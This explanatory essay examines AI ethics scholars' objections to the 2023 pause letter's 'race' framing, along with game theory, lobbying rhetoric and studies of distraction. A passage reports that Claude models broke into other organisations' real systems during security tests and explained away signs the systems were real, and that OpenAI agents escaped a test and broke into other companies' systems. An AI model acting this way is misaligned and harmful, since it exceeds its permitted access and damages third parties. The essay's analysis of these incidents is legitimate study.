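# AI ethics scholars' objections to the pause letter's account of an AI race

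## The pause letter and the statement against it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter described the laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race". Within days, four scholars whose research the institute had cited in support responded that the letter was hype. They agreed that companies were competing but disputed what the companies were competing to build, and they denied that the rest of society could only adjust to the result.

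The ethics scholars' reply to the pause letter is part of a wider debate over race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that no competitor can safely lose or quit. Other critics argue that this framing helps the industry sell and lobby, and some security scholars doubt that states are in an AI "arms race".

### What the institute asked for

OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It followed ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in late 2022. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that rival companies had since rushed to release similar products.

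The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter, presents this competition as a failure of planning. The institute wrote that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, yet nobody was planning for it with matching care. Instead, laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build and release "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. The institute was thus describing a loss of control over both the race and the machines it produces. It then asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans, or risk losing control of civilization. It added that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

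The institute's main request was that all laboratories pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public, verifiable and joined by every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. AI work in general could continue. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with the expected economic and political disruption.

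In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute offered a reason why laboratories worried about the risks might not pause on their own. It guessed that the companies would like to pause but "might feel competitive pressure" to keep training and releasing larger models. A public commitment by all of them at once would lift that pressure. This is a coordination problem, and it gives "locked in" a fairly definite meaning: each company keeps running because it expects the others to.

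More than 1,100 people had signed by the night of Tuesday 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), and the count on the institute's page later reached 31,810. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom the institute had consulted on the draft, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several researchers at Google's DeepMind. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* pointed out that nobody from OpenAI had signed. The early list also carried forged names, including those of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, until the institute began to verify each one. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, did sign, but wrote within hours that a six-month pause was probably not the best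 idea.

The institute's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but the letter's critics and Vice say it was published on 28 March. The institute has said that someone shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, so 22 March is probably the date of the text it circulated for signature, and 28 March the day the public saw it.

### The four critics and their paper

The reply came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where McMillan-Major also worked. Mitchell had overseen ethical AI research at Google and by 2023 was chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face.

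They were connected by the Stochastic Parrots paper, which had led to Gebru's departure from Google. In December 2020 she announced that the company had forced her out over it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication and that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives both accounts and reports that more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Mitchell signed the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and gave her employer as "The Aether". Three other collaborators are not listed on it, though Bender later named them on her slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022). The 2023 reply was therefore issued on behalf of the "listed authors".

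*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is about the size of language models. It tabulates their growth over about two years, from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. It observes that institutions were "seemingly competing to produce ever larger LMs". The four had thus described a race, and asked whether it was necessary, two years before the institute's letter.

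They found four kinds of cost.

- **Environment and money.** One training procedure emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for the average person. The people most exposed to climate change, in the Maldives or Sudan for instance, seldom speak a language that the largest models serve.
- **Training data.** Text from the internet over-represents the people who write most of it. GPT-2's developers gathered their text by following links from Reddit, whose American users were 67 per cent men in a 2016 survey. Once a dataset grows too large to document, nobody can trace the biases in it or answer for them.
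- **Research effort.** Models were posting high scores on tests of language understanding without, the four argued, understanding anything. The scores drew researchers away from other approaches.
- **Synthetic text.** A language model on their account stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because that is what people do with fluent language, and then trust it. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

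None of these harms depends on a machine being intelligent, though the last depends on people thinking it is. The paper therefore recommends collecting only as much data as can be documented, weighing the harms before building a system, looking into watermarks for synthetic text, and treating systems that mimic humans as a danger in their own right.

### The quarrel over a footnote

The pause letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote to that phrase lists twelve works in alphabetical order, with the Stochastic Parrots paper first. The others include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which do concern very capable machines.

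Gebru objected on 30 March in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research* (2023). She wrote that one of the paper's main points was that *claiming* large language models have "human-competitive intelligence" causes one of their biggest harms. The institute had cited the paper for roughly the opposite of its message. Bender called the letter a "hot mess", "just dripping with AI hype", in posts quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023). The critics use "AI hype" to mean claims that overstate what AI systems can do or will become. Fearful claims count as much as hopeful ones, because a warning that a product may take over civilization still credits it with remarkable powers.

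Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation to Reuters, saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is a weak defence, because Bender and Gebru dispute that sentence. They would agree that language models pose serious risks, as they had argued in their paper, but would not accept the premise that the risks come from intelligence rivalling that of humans. Gebru's summary slightly overstates the paper's emphasis on hype, which she and her colleagues treated in 2021 as one hazard among several, but she was right about the direction of the argument.

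Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another scholar in the footnote, had a similar complaint. She had argued that AI already in use could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the institute also cited, stood by the letter.

Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a fair proxy for a system's power. She said that by taking questionable ideas for granted, the letter advanced priorities and "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

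### The statement of 31 March

On 31 March the four replied together in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), published through Gebru's institute. Its summary opens with their thesis that so-called AI is already doing real harm, and that the harm comes from "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems. Much of the statement turns attention back to those people and companies.

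The four scholars began their statement by agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had made some of them themselves in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these good proposals and steered discussion towards the risks of imagined minds. Fox Business reprinted the passage in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

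They traced this emphasis to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even a small cut in the chance of extinction can seem to outweigh a great deal of suffering now. The four called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of AI systems in use. They described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, broadly aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. The letter therefore did not surprise them, but they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it and how warmly the press had received it.

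They accused the institute of leaving out three kinds of present harm. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms. The spread of synthetic media reproduces systems of oppression and damages the information that people rely on. Power also becomes concentrated in a few hands, which deepens inequality. Recent press reports had described Kenyan contractors on poverty-level wages who reviewed graphic material to improve ChatGPT, and the philosopher Émile Torres cited their treatment in criticising the letter in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. On Twitter, Gebru mocked the letter's promise of "human flourishing" with the same kind of work in mind. The institute replied in its FAQs that it was also concerned about bias, misinformation, labour and concentrated power, and saw no need to choose between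 these and larger dangers.

Next comes the objection to the letter's language. It is dangerous, the four wrote, to be distracted by a fantasy of AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse. Talk that inflates the abilities of automated systems and gives them human traits makes people believe in "a sentient being behind the synthetic media". They named two consequences. People come to trust the output of programs like ChatGPT uncritically. They also assign agency to the wrong party, when accountability lies with the builders and not with the artefact. If a "digital mind" does the damage, the company that chose its training data and put it on the market recedes from view. (A footnote makes a sourer point. The institute had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. Eugenics, the four answered, has done real harm since the nineteenth century and continues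 today.)

The four scholars mainly demand disclosure and liability. They want people always to know when they are looking at synthetic media, and they want organisations that build AI systems to be required to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also want the companies that build and deploy these tools to be responsible for making them safe, and builders to be accountable for what their products put out. In the pause letter, the institute had also asked for liability and for ways to identify synthetic content, but it had not asked companies to publish their training data. The four neither backed nor opposed the six-month pause.

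They agreed with the institute that decisions about AI development should not fall to unelected tech leaders, but added that they should not fall to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley who were enjoying what the institute had called an "AI summer" either. They said the people most affected should have a say, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", women whom authorities force to wear particular clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

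### What they rejected about the race

The passage on the race comes near the end of the statement and starts by responding to a different part of the letter. The institute had hoped to "give society a chance to adapt", and had called for institutions to cope with the disruptions "that AI will cause". The four thought this treated the future as settled, and they did not accept that the public's role was to adjust to what a few privileged people decide to build. They denied that the race was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run" and called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* singled out these lines as the core of their case. The four therefore argued that regulation protecting people's rights and interests should shape what corporations do.

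So the statement grants that there is a race. Bender had been blunter in a Twitter thread about the letter that week. "Yes, AI labs are locked in an out-of-control race", she wrote, but she denied that anyone had built a digital mind or was on the way to building one. Her thread accepts that the race is out of control, while the statement insists that it consists of decisions. The two are consistent if "out of control" means that nobody is currently restraining the companies, since an unrestrained company can still be regulated. The four did not accept that nobody *could* restrain the companies, or that the public could choose only how fast the race goes.

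The institute also warned of losing control over systems that not even their creators can understand or predict. On this point the four were closer to the institute than their tone suggests. They had complained in 2021 of "unfathomable training data", and Bender told MIT Technology Review at the time that the people building the models "can't actually get their arms around the data". But while the institute saw the opacity as a sign of minds growing more powerful than their makers could manage, Bender and her colleagues attributed it to developers' decision to gather more text than they were willing to pay anyone to document, when they could have gathered less.

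## Testing the statement's claims about choice, digital minds and distraction

If the race consists of decisions, as the four scholars wrote, the companies could presumably decide differently. But the best decision for each company may depend on what its rivals do. In an invented example, two firms each choose whether to slow down or rush, and the numbers stand for whatever the firms care about, such as profit.

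| | Firm B slows | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose Firm A expects Firm B to slow down. A gets 3 points if it slows too and 4 if it rushes, so it rushes. If A expects B to rush, it gets 1 point by slowing and 2 by rushing, so it still rushes. B reasons the same way, and both finish with 2 points when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody forces either firm to rush, and either could slow down if it accepted losing a point. The four scholars are therefore right that such a race consists of decisions driven by profit, and the Future of Life Institute is right that a firm can be stuck in one.

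Rushing beats slowing by exactly one point whatever the other firm does, so any penalty above 1 for rushing makes slowing the better choice. With a penalty of 2, a lone rusher gets 2 points instead of 4, and two rushers get 0 each, so slowing scores higher in both cases (3 against 2, and 1 against 0). Liability for harm, which the four wanted, could work as such a penalty. A government moratorium, which the institute wanted as a fallback, removes the option of rushing. A voluntary pause is the weakest of these remedies because each firm that joins still gains by breaking its word, which is presumably why the institute insisted on a pause that outsiders could verify.

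### Why the companies did not stop

Max Tegmark, who had not expected the letter to stop the companies, explained its failure in much the same terms six months later. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but "were trapped in this race to the bottom", meaning competition in which rivals cut safety or testing to avoid falling behind. He concluded that "no company can pause alone".

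This evidence is second-hand, and an executive risks little by telling a campaigner privately that he would like to stop. But by 2026 executives were saying so publicly. At Davos that January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also preferred a slower pace but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described their message as one of helplessness. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they cited "intense competitive pressure".

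Tegmark's claim that "no company can pause alone" is still too strong. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. By early September it had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. A company can evidently stop for a while for its own reasons, but the executives doubt that it can stop for long while its rivals carry on.

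Antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might also prevent the companies from coordinating a pause, as Felstead (2026) pointed out after Anthropic raised the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that bind every company at once and let someone check that a slowdown is real. This strengthens the four scholars' case for public regulation, since goodwill would not be enough even if all the companies had it.

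Companies can also influence whether such rules exist. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to the laboratories' appeals by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. In the two-firm example, this amounts to lobbying against the penalty. A firm that does so has chosen to keep the race hard to leave, even if it dislikes being in it.

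The institute later moved towards the four on this point. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote on its behalf in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, that they were "placing profit above people", and that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". By July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark was objecting to the question of what AI *will* do because it makes people seem like "passive bystanders", which is nearly the same complaint the four had made about his institute's letter. He proposed that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they sell anything, as restaurants and drug makers do.

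### Whether rushing pays at all

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes the example's assumption that a firm gains by rushing. She wrote in Time in 2023 that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob, who might go first.

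Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may be playing chess with determination, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters. Likewise, if a city sees its enemies dragging large wooden horses through their gates, that does not show that the city should want one.

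Her argument changes one number in the example. The lone rusher now gets 2 instead of 4, because the system it hurried to build may turn out badly for its owner as well. If B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A still does better by rushing, with 2 against 1. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both firms slow and one in which both rush, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that rushes always gets 2, while a firm that slows gets 3 if its rival slows and 1 if its rival rushes, so a firm should slow if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow.

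Firms in this second game need reassurance more than punishment. Grace's suggestions (talking, making commitments and checking that others keep them) could be enough, whereas in the first game they would fail without a penalty. Insisting that rivals will never slow down does damage in the second game, because firms that come to believe it have good reason to rush.

The four scholars said the race served profit. Grace goes further and says it may not serve even that. But in her account the lone rusher does badly mainly because advanced AI may escape its owner's control, a premise the four reject. Tegmark likewise argues that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose". Without that danger, the rusher keeps its payoff of 4 and the first game applies. So the less one believes in the danger, the harder the race is to leave without regulation. The four can hold both of their views, but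 they then need regulation more than Grace does.

Nobody has measured the real payoffs. Grace lists some of what we would need to know, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one developer's caution protects the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She therefore claims only that going fast is not *clearly* in anyone's interest. She also points out that for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a good deal to the investors and researchers involved. The four could accept this point without believing in dangerous AI at all.

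### Capability without the question of minds

The institute's phrase "powerful digital minds" combines a claim about what the systems can do with a claim about what they are, and the four scholars dismissed both together.

The scholars had fair grounds to doubt AI's capability in March 2023. Even Tegmark, using a measure he had helped devise, estimated in July 2026 that GPT-4 was only 27 per cent of the way to matching a well-educated human in every area. But results in 2026 have made their dismissal outdated. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

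On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) says that is likely more Lean code than humans had ever written. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had accepted the proof.

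The new proofs contradict the reading of "stochastic parrot" that says language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They do not settle the 2021 paper's narrower claim that the models produce text without reference to meaning. A Lean proof is correct because of its form, and a program can check it rule by rule without any person or machine understanding it. In this case, people hardly understand the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

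That does not show that Claude understood nothing, either. Mathematicians can understand a proof and still explain it terribly, and finding a proof of this size is a very different task from checking one. Some philosophers would count the ability to find it as a kind of understanding. Others would want evidence that the symbols mean something to the system, which a finished proof cannot provide.

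Mathematics has no bearing on whether such a system feels anything. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". The institute took digital minds for granted and Bender ruled them out, but neither had the evidence to be so sure.

Most of the risks in the pause letter do not depend on whether AI systems have minds. A program that can find flaws in widely used software can help someone do damage whether or not it has any inner life. The four scholars' argument about accountability also holds up either way, because even a very capable product has a maker who decided to build and sell it. But even if the scholars are right that these systems have no minds, that is no reason to treat the dangers of a powerful system as imaginary.

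### Control by withholding release

The institute worried that developers could not "reliably control" their systems. In her thread about the letter, Bender replied that they could control ChatGPT by simply not offering it to the public as a source of bad information. This would prevent the harm she had in mind, because synthetic text can't mislead people who have no access to it.

It works less well for systems that act. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during the kind of security tests the company runs before releasing a model.

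One can read this as human error. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes nothing would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. People set up the faulty tests and are answerable for them. The four scholars say one should always describe harm from AI this way.

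The other reading is that the danger arose before there was any release to withhold. Anthropic had received no warning from its own auditing of misbehaviour this serious. In July the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real.

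Both readings are sound. The misconfiguration shows who was responsible, and the failed audit shows that keeping a model off the market does not by itself keep it under control. Bender could rightly reply that developers can choose earlier not to build such a model, or not to test it until the environment is secure, but this moves the point of control from products to development. On this point the incidents support the institute's proposed pause in training.

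### Whether doom distracts

The last claim is that alarm about future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The four offered no data for this causal claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

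In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Across the three studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

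The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column is the adjusted p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
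| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a result that narrowly missed significance. The third study was larger and did not reproduce it. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes commented in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* take attention away from present problems.

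She was right to say "automatically", because the experiments measured only what individuals thought just after reading a handful of headlines. They cannot show the effect on a legislature's timetable or a foundation's budget, where time and money spent on one problem are unavailable for another. Editors may also give extinction the space that bias or labour would have had, which the experiments could not detect because the researchers picked the headlines. The four scholars were worried about the direction of public debate, so these effects matter most to their argument.

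Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked in late 2023 for some signs that concern about existential risk was distracting from AI's present harms. He disclosed that his views were closer to those of people worried about existential risk. Gebru's institute, DAIR, had received $1 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in 2021, and in August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, Ford gave it another $1.1 million over two years. That month Ford also gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It was the group's largest Ford grant to date. Prominent critics of present harms were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

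Grunewald also compared Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He called this weak evidence because his model left out other factors that could affect both kinds of search. His figures can't show how much money or attention the critics would have had without the extinction warnings.

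Those warnings may not be especially effective with the public, a later study suggests. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and reports that existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group, while jobs and children mobilised them most. This supports the four scholars' choice of subject better than it supports their fear of being drowned out.

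The evidence from governments is more mixed. Grunewald noted that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after a year of extinction warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to those wider harms.

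## The argument that race talk serves as marketing and lobbying

In their statement, the four scholars called the pause letter hype but said little about who profits from hype. Bender remarked in 2023 that it helps the people who build AI systems sell them. Other critics have developed that remark into a larger argument that talk of an AI race advertises the industry and helps its lobbyists. No single critic makes the whole argument, and some parts of it have much better evidence than others.

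### From warning to subsidy

The argument starts with the idea that a warning about AI can also advertise it. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's institute DAIR, make this case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Bender explained in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that calling a system so powerful that it will kill everyone "is a way of saying it's very powerful". She and Hanna argue that "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, both think AI is imminent and inevitable and disagree only about the outcome. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from the book, adds that false comparisons between machines and human brains inspire awe, which founders use to raise money from investors afraid of missing out.

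If AI is inevitable, people can decide only how quickly it arrives. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social consequences of AI, applies this point to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AI's False Gods* (2025). AGI is a loose term for AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Companies keep announcing that it is near, and that if one of them does not build it, another will. The institute argues that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing, "as though the race to create AGI has its own momentum", and reduces public debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. The four scholars had made nearly the same complaint about the pause letter.

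In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations". They argued that this helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Two months earlier, the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) had described the same pattern, with industry and national security figures citing China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to ask for public money.

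The tactic predates today's AI companies. According to Bender and Hanna, the founders of AI research in the 1950s won military funding by stressing the contest with the Soviet Union. The AI Now Institute recounts that in the 1980s, fear of Japan helped the Reagan administration justify a billion-dollar computing programme that failed to meet its goals.

Finally, talk of a race shifts blame away from the companies. In the KQED interview, Bender gave the example of the sentence "AI needs lots and lots of data". She said that people who want to build a system are amassing the data, and that the usual wording "shifts the people out of the frame". She was talking about AI systems, but one can say the same of "the race", since describing it as having its own momentum suggests that no chief executive chose to take part. The AI Now Institute adds that once AI becomes a national cause, companies can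 portray a demand for accountability as an attack on the national interest.

### Slowing down and winning

Critics who argue this way often group together two messages that recommend opposite things. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the race was out of control and that everyone should slow down. Companies and governments say that there is a race and that their side must win it. Both messages present AI as enormously powerful, but believing the pause letter would lead a government to halt the largest training runs, whereas believing the companies would lead it to help pay for them.

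Researchers at the AI Now Institute argue that warnings of existential risk portray AI as all-powerful and so feed the idea that the United States must keep it from China. They point to increasingly strict American controls on exports of advanced chips.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history published in 2026, gives names and dates that support this argument. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, partly because officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two think tanks that shaped the administration's views, CSET and RAND, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes (and, as the article discloses, Transformer's main funder). Dario Amodei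 of Anthropic, who warns about AI's dangers, has also called for a coalition of allied countries to build AI quickly and deny chips to their rivals.

Some influential people did want to beat China because they feared powerful AI, but others call for winning the race without sharing that fear. American companies were already using the argument that the US must win in 2018, five years before the pause letter, and some of its keenest supporters reject the alarm about AI altogether. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", yet his colleagues based their AI strategy on winning. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance.

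The link does not always benefit the industry either. The chip controls closed a large market to Nvidia, which called them "misguided", and the AI Now Institute concedes that the race now hurts some firms as well as helping them.

### How companies have used China

Plenty of evidence, much of it in companies' own words, shows that they use the call to win the AI race for lobbying. The AI Now Institute and Transformer have collected examples from several fights over regulation.

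| Year | Who | What they opposed | How they brought in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Breaking up Facebook | His notes for a congressional hearing said "break up strengthens Chinese companies" |
| 2021 | CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook | Four antitrust bills | It said limits on mergers would bind American firms but not foreign ones |
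| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models | It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | A patchwork of state AI laws | Its television and Facebook advertisements warned of an AI race with China |

Some of these campaigns hid their backers. After the CCIA published its paper, twelve former defence officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The lobbyists were also selective about China. The AI Now Institute points out that while they warned against antitrust action in America, the Chinese government was taking tougher action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. Opponents of privacy law spoke as if Chinese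 firms could use personal data freely, although China had been passing data protection laws and the United States had no federal one.

Others used the race to ask for money. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Department of Defense contract in 2022.

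The fullest example is OpenAI's (2025) submission to the White House that March, when the administration was preparing its AI plan. OpenAI complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures, which it said would burden American firms while China benefited. It proposed exempting companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on the security of advanced models. It also wanted the government to support new infrastructure and use more AI itself, arguing that China could marshal resources quickly and that Chinese agencies were already using AI more.

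OpenAI also wanted to train its models on copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over" (quoted on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). In *OpenAI #11*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's position on copyright defensible but was amazed by its rhetoric, which he summed up as a threat that "the authoritarians will conquer us".

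In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million, according to Transformer. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### What the government did

The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. According to the introduction, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), the United States must win the race for global dominance in AI "just like we won the space race". On the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page, officials promise that victory will bring "a new era of human flourishing". The Future of Life Institute had also cited a flourishing future, but as a reason to pause. Axios (2025) summed up the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants "in the name of global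 competition".

The details in AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) partly support this. The administration told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulation when deciding whether to give it AI-related funds. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's existing investigations to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

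But the plan, though friendly to the industry, did not grant all its wishes. Officials wrote that Washington should not stop states from passing "prudent laws", which gave OpenAI less than it had asked for. They also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government tests of the most advanced models.

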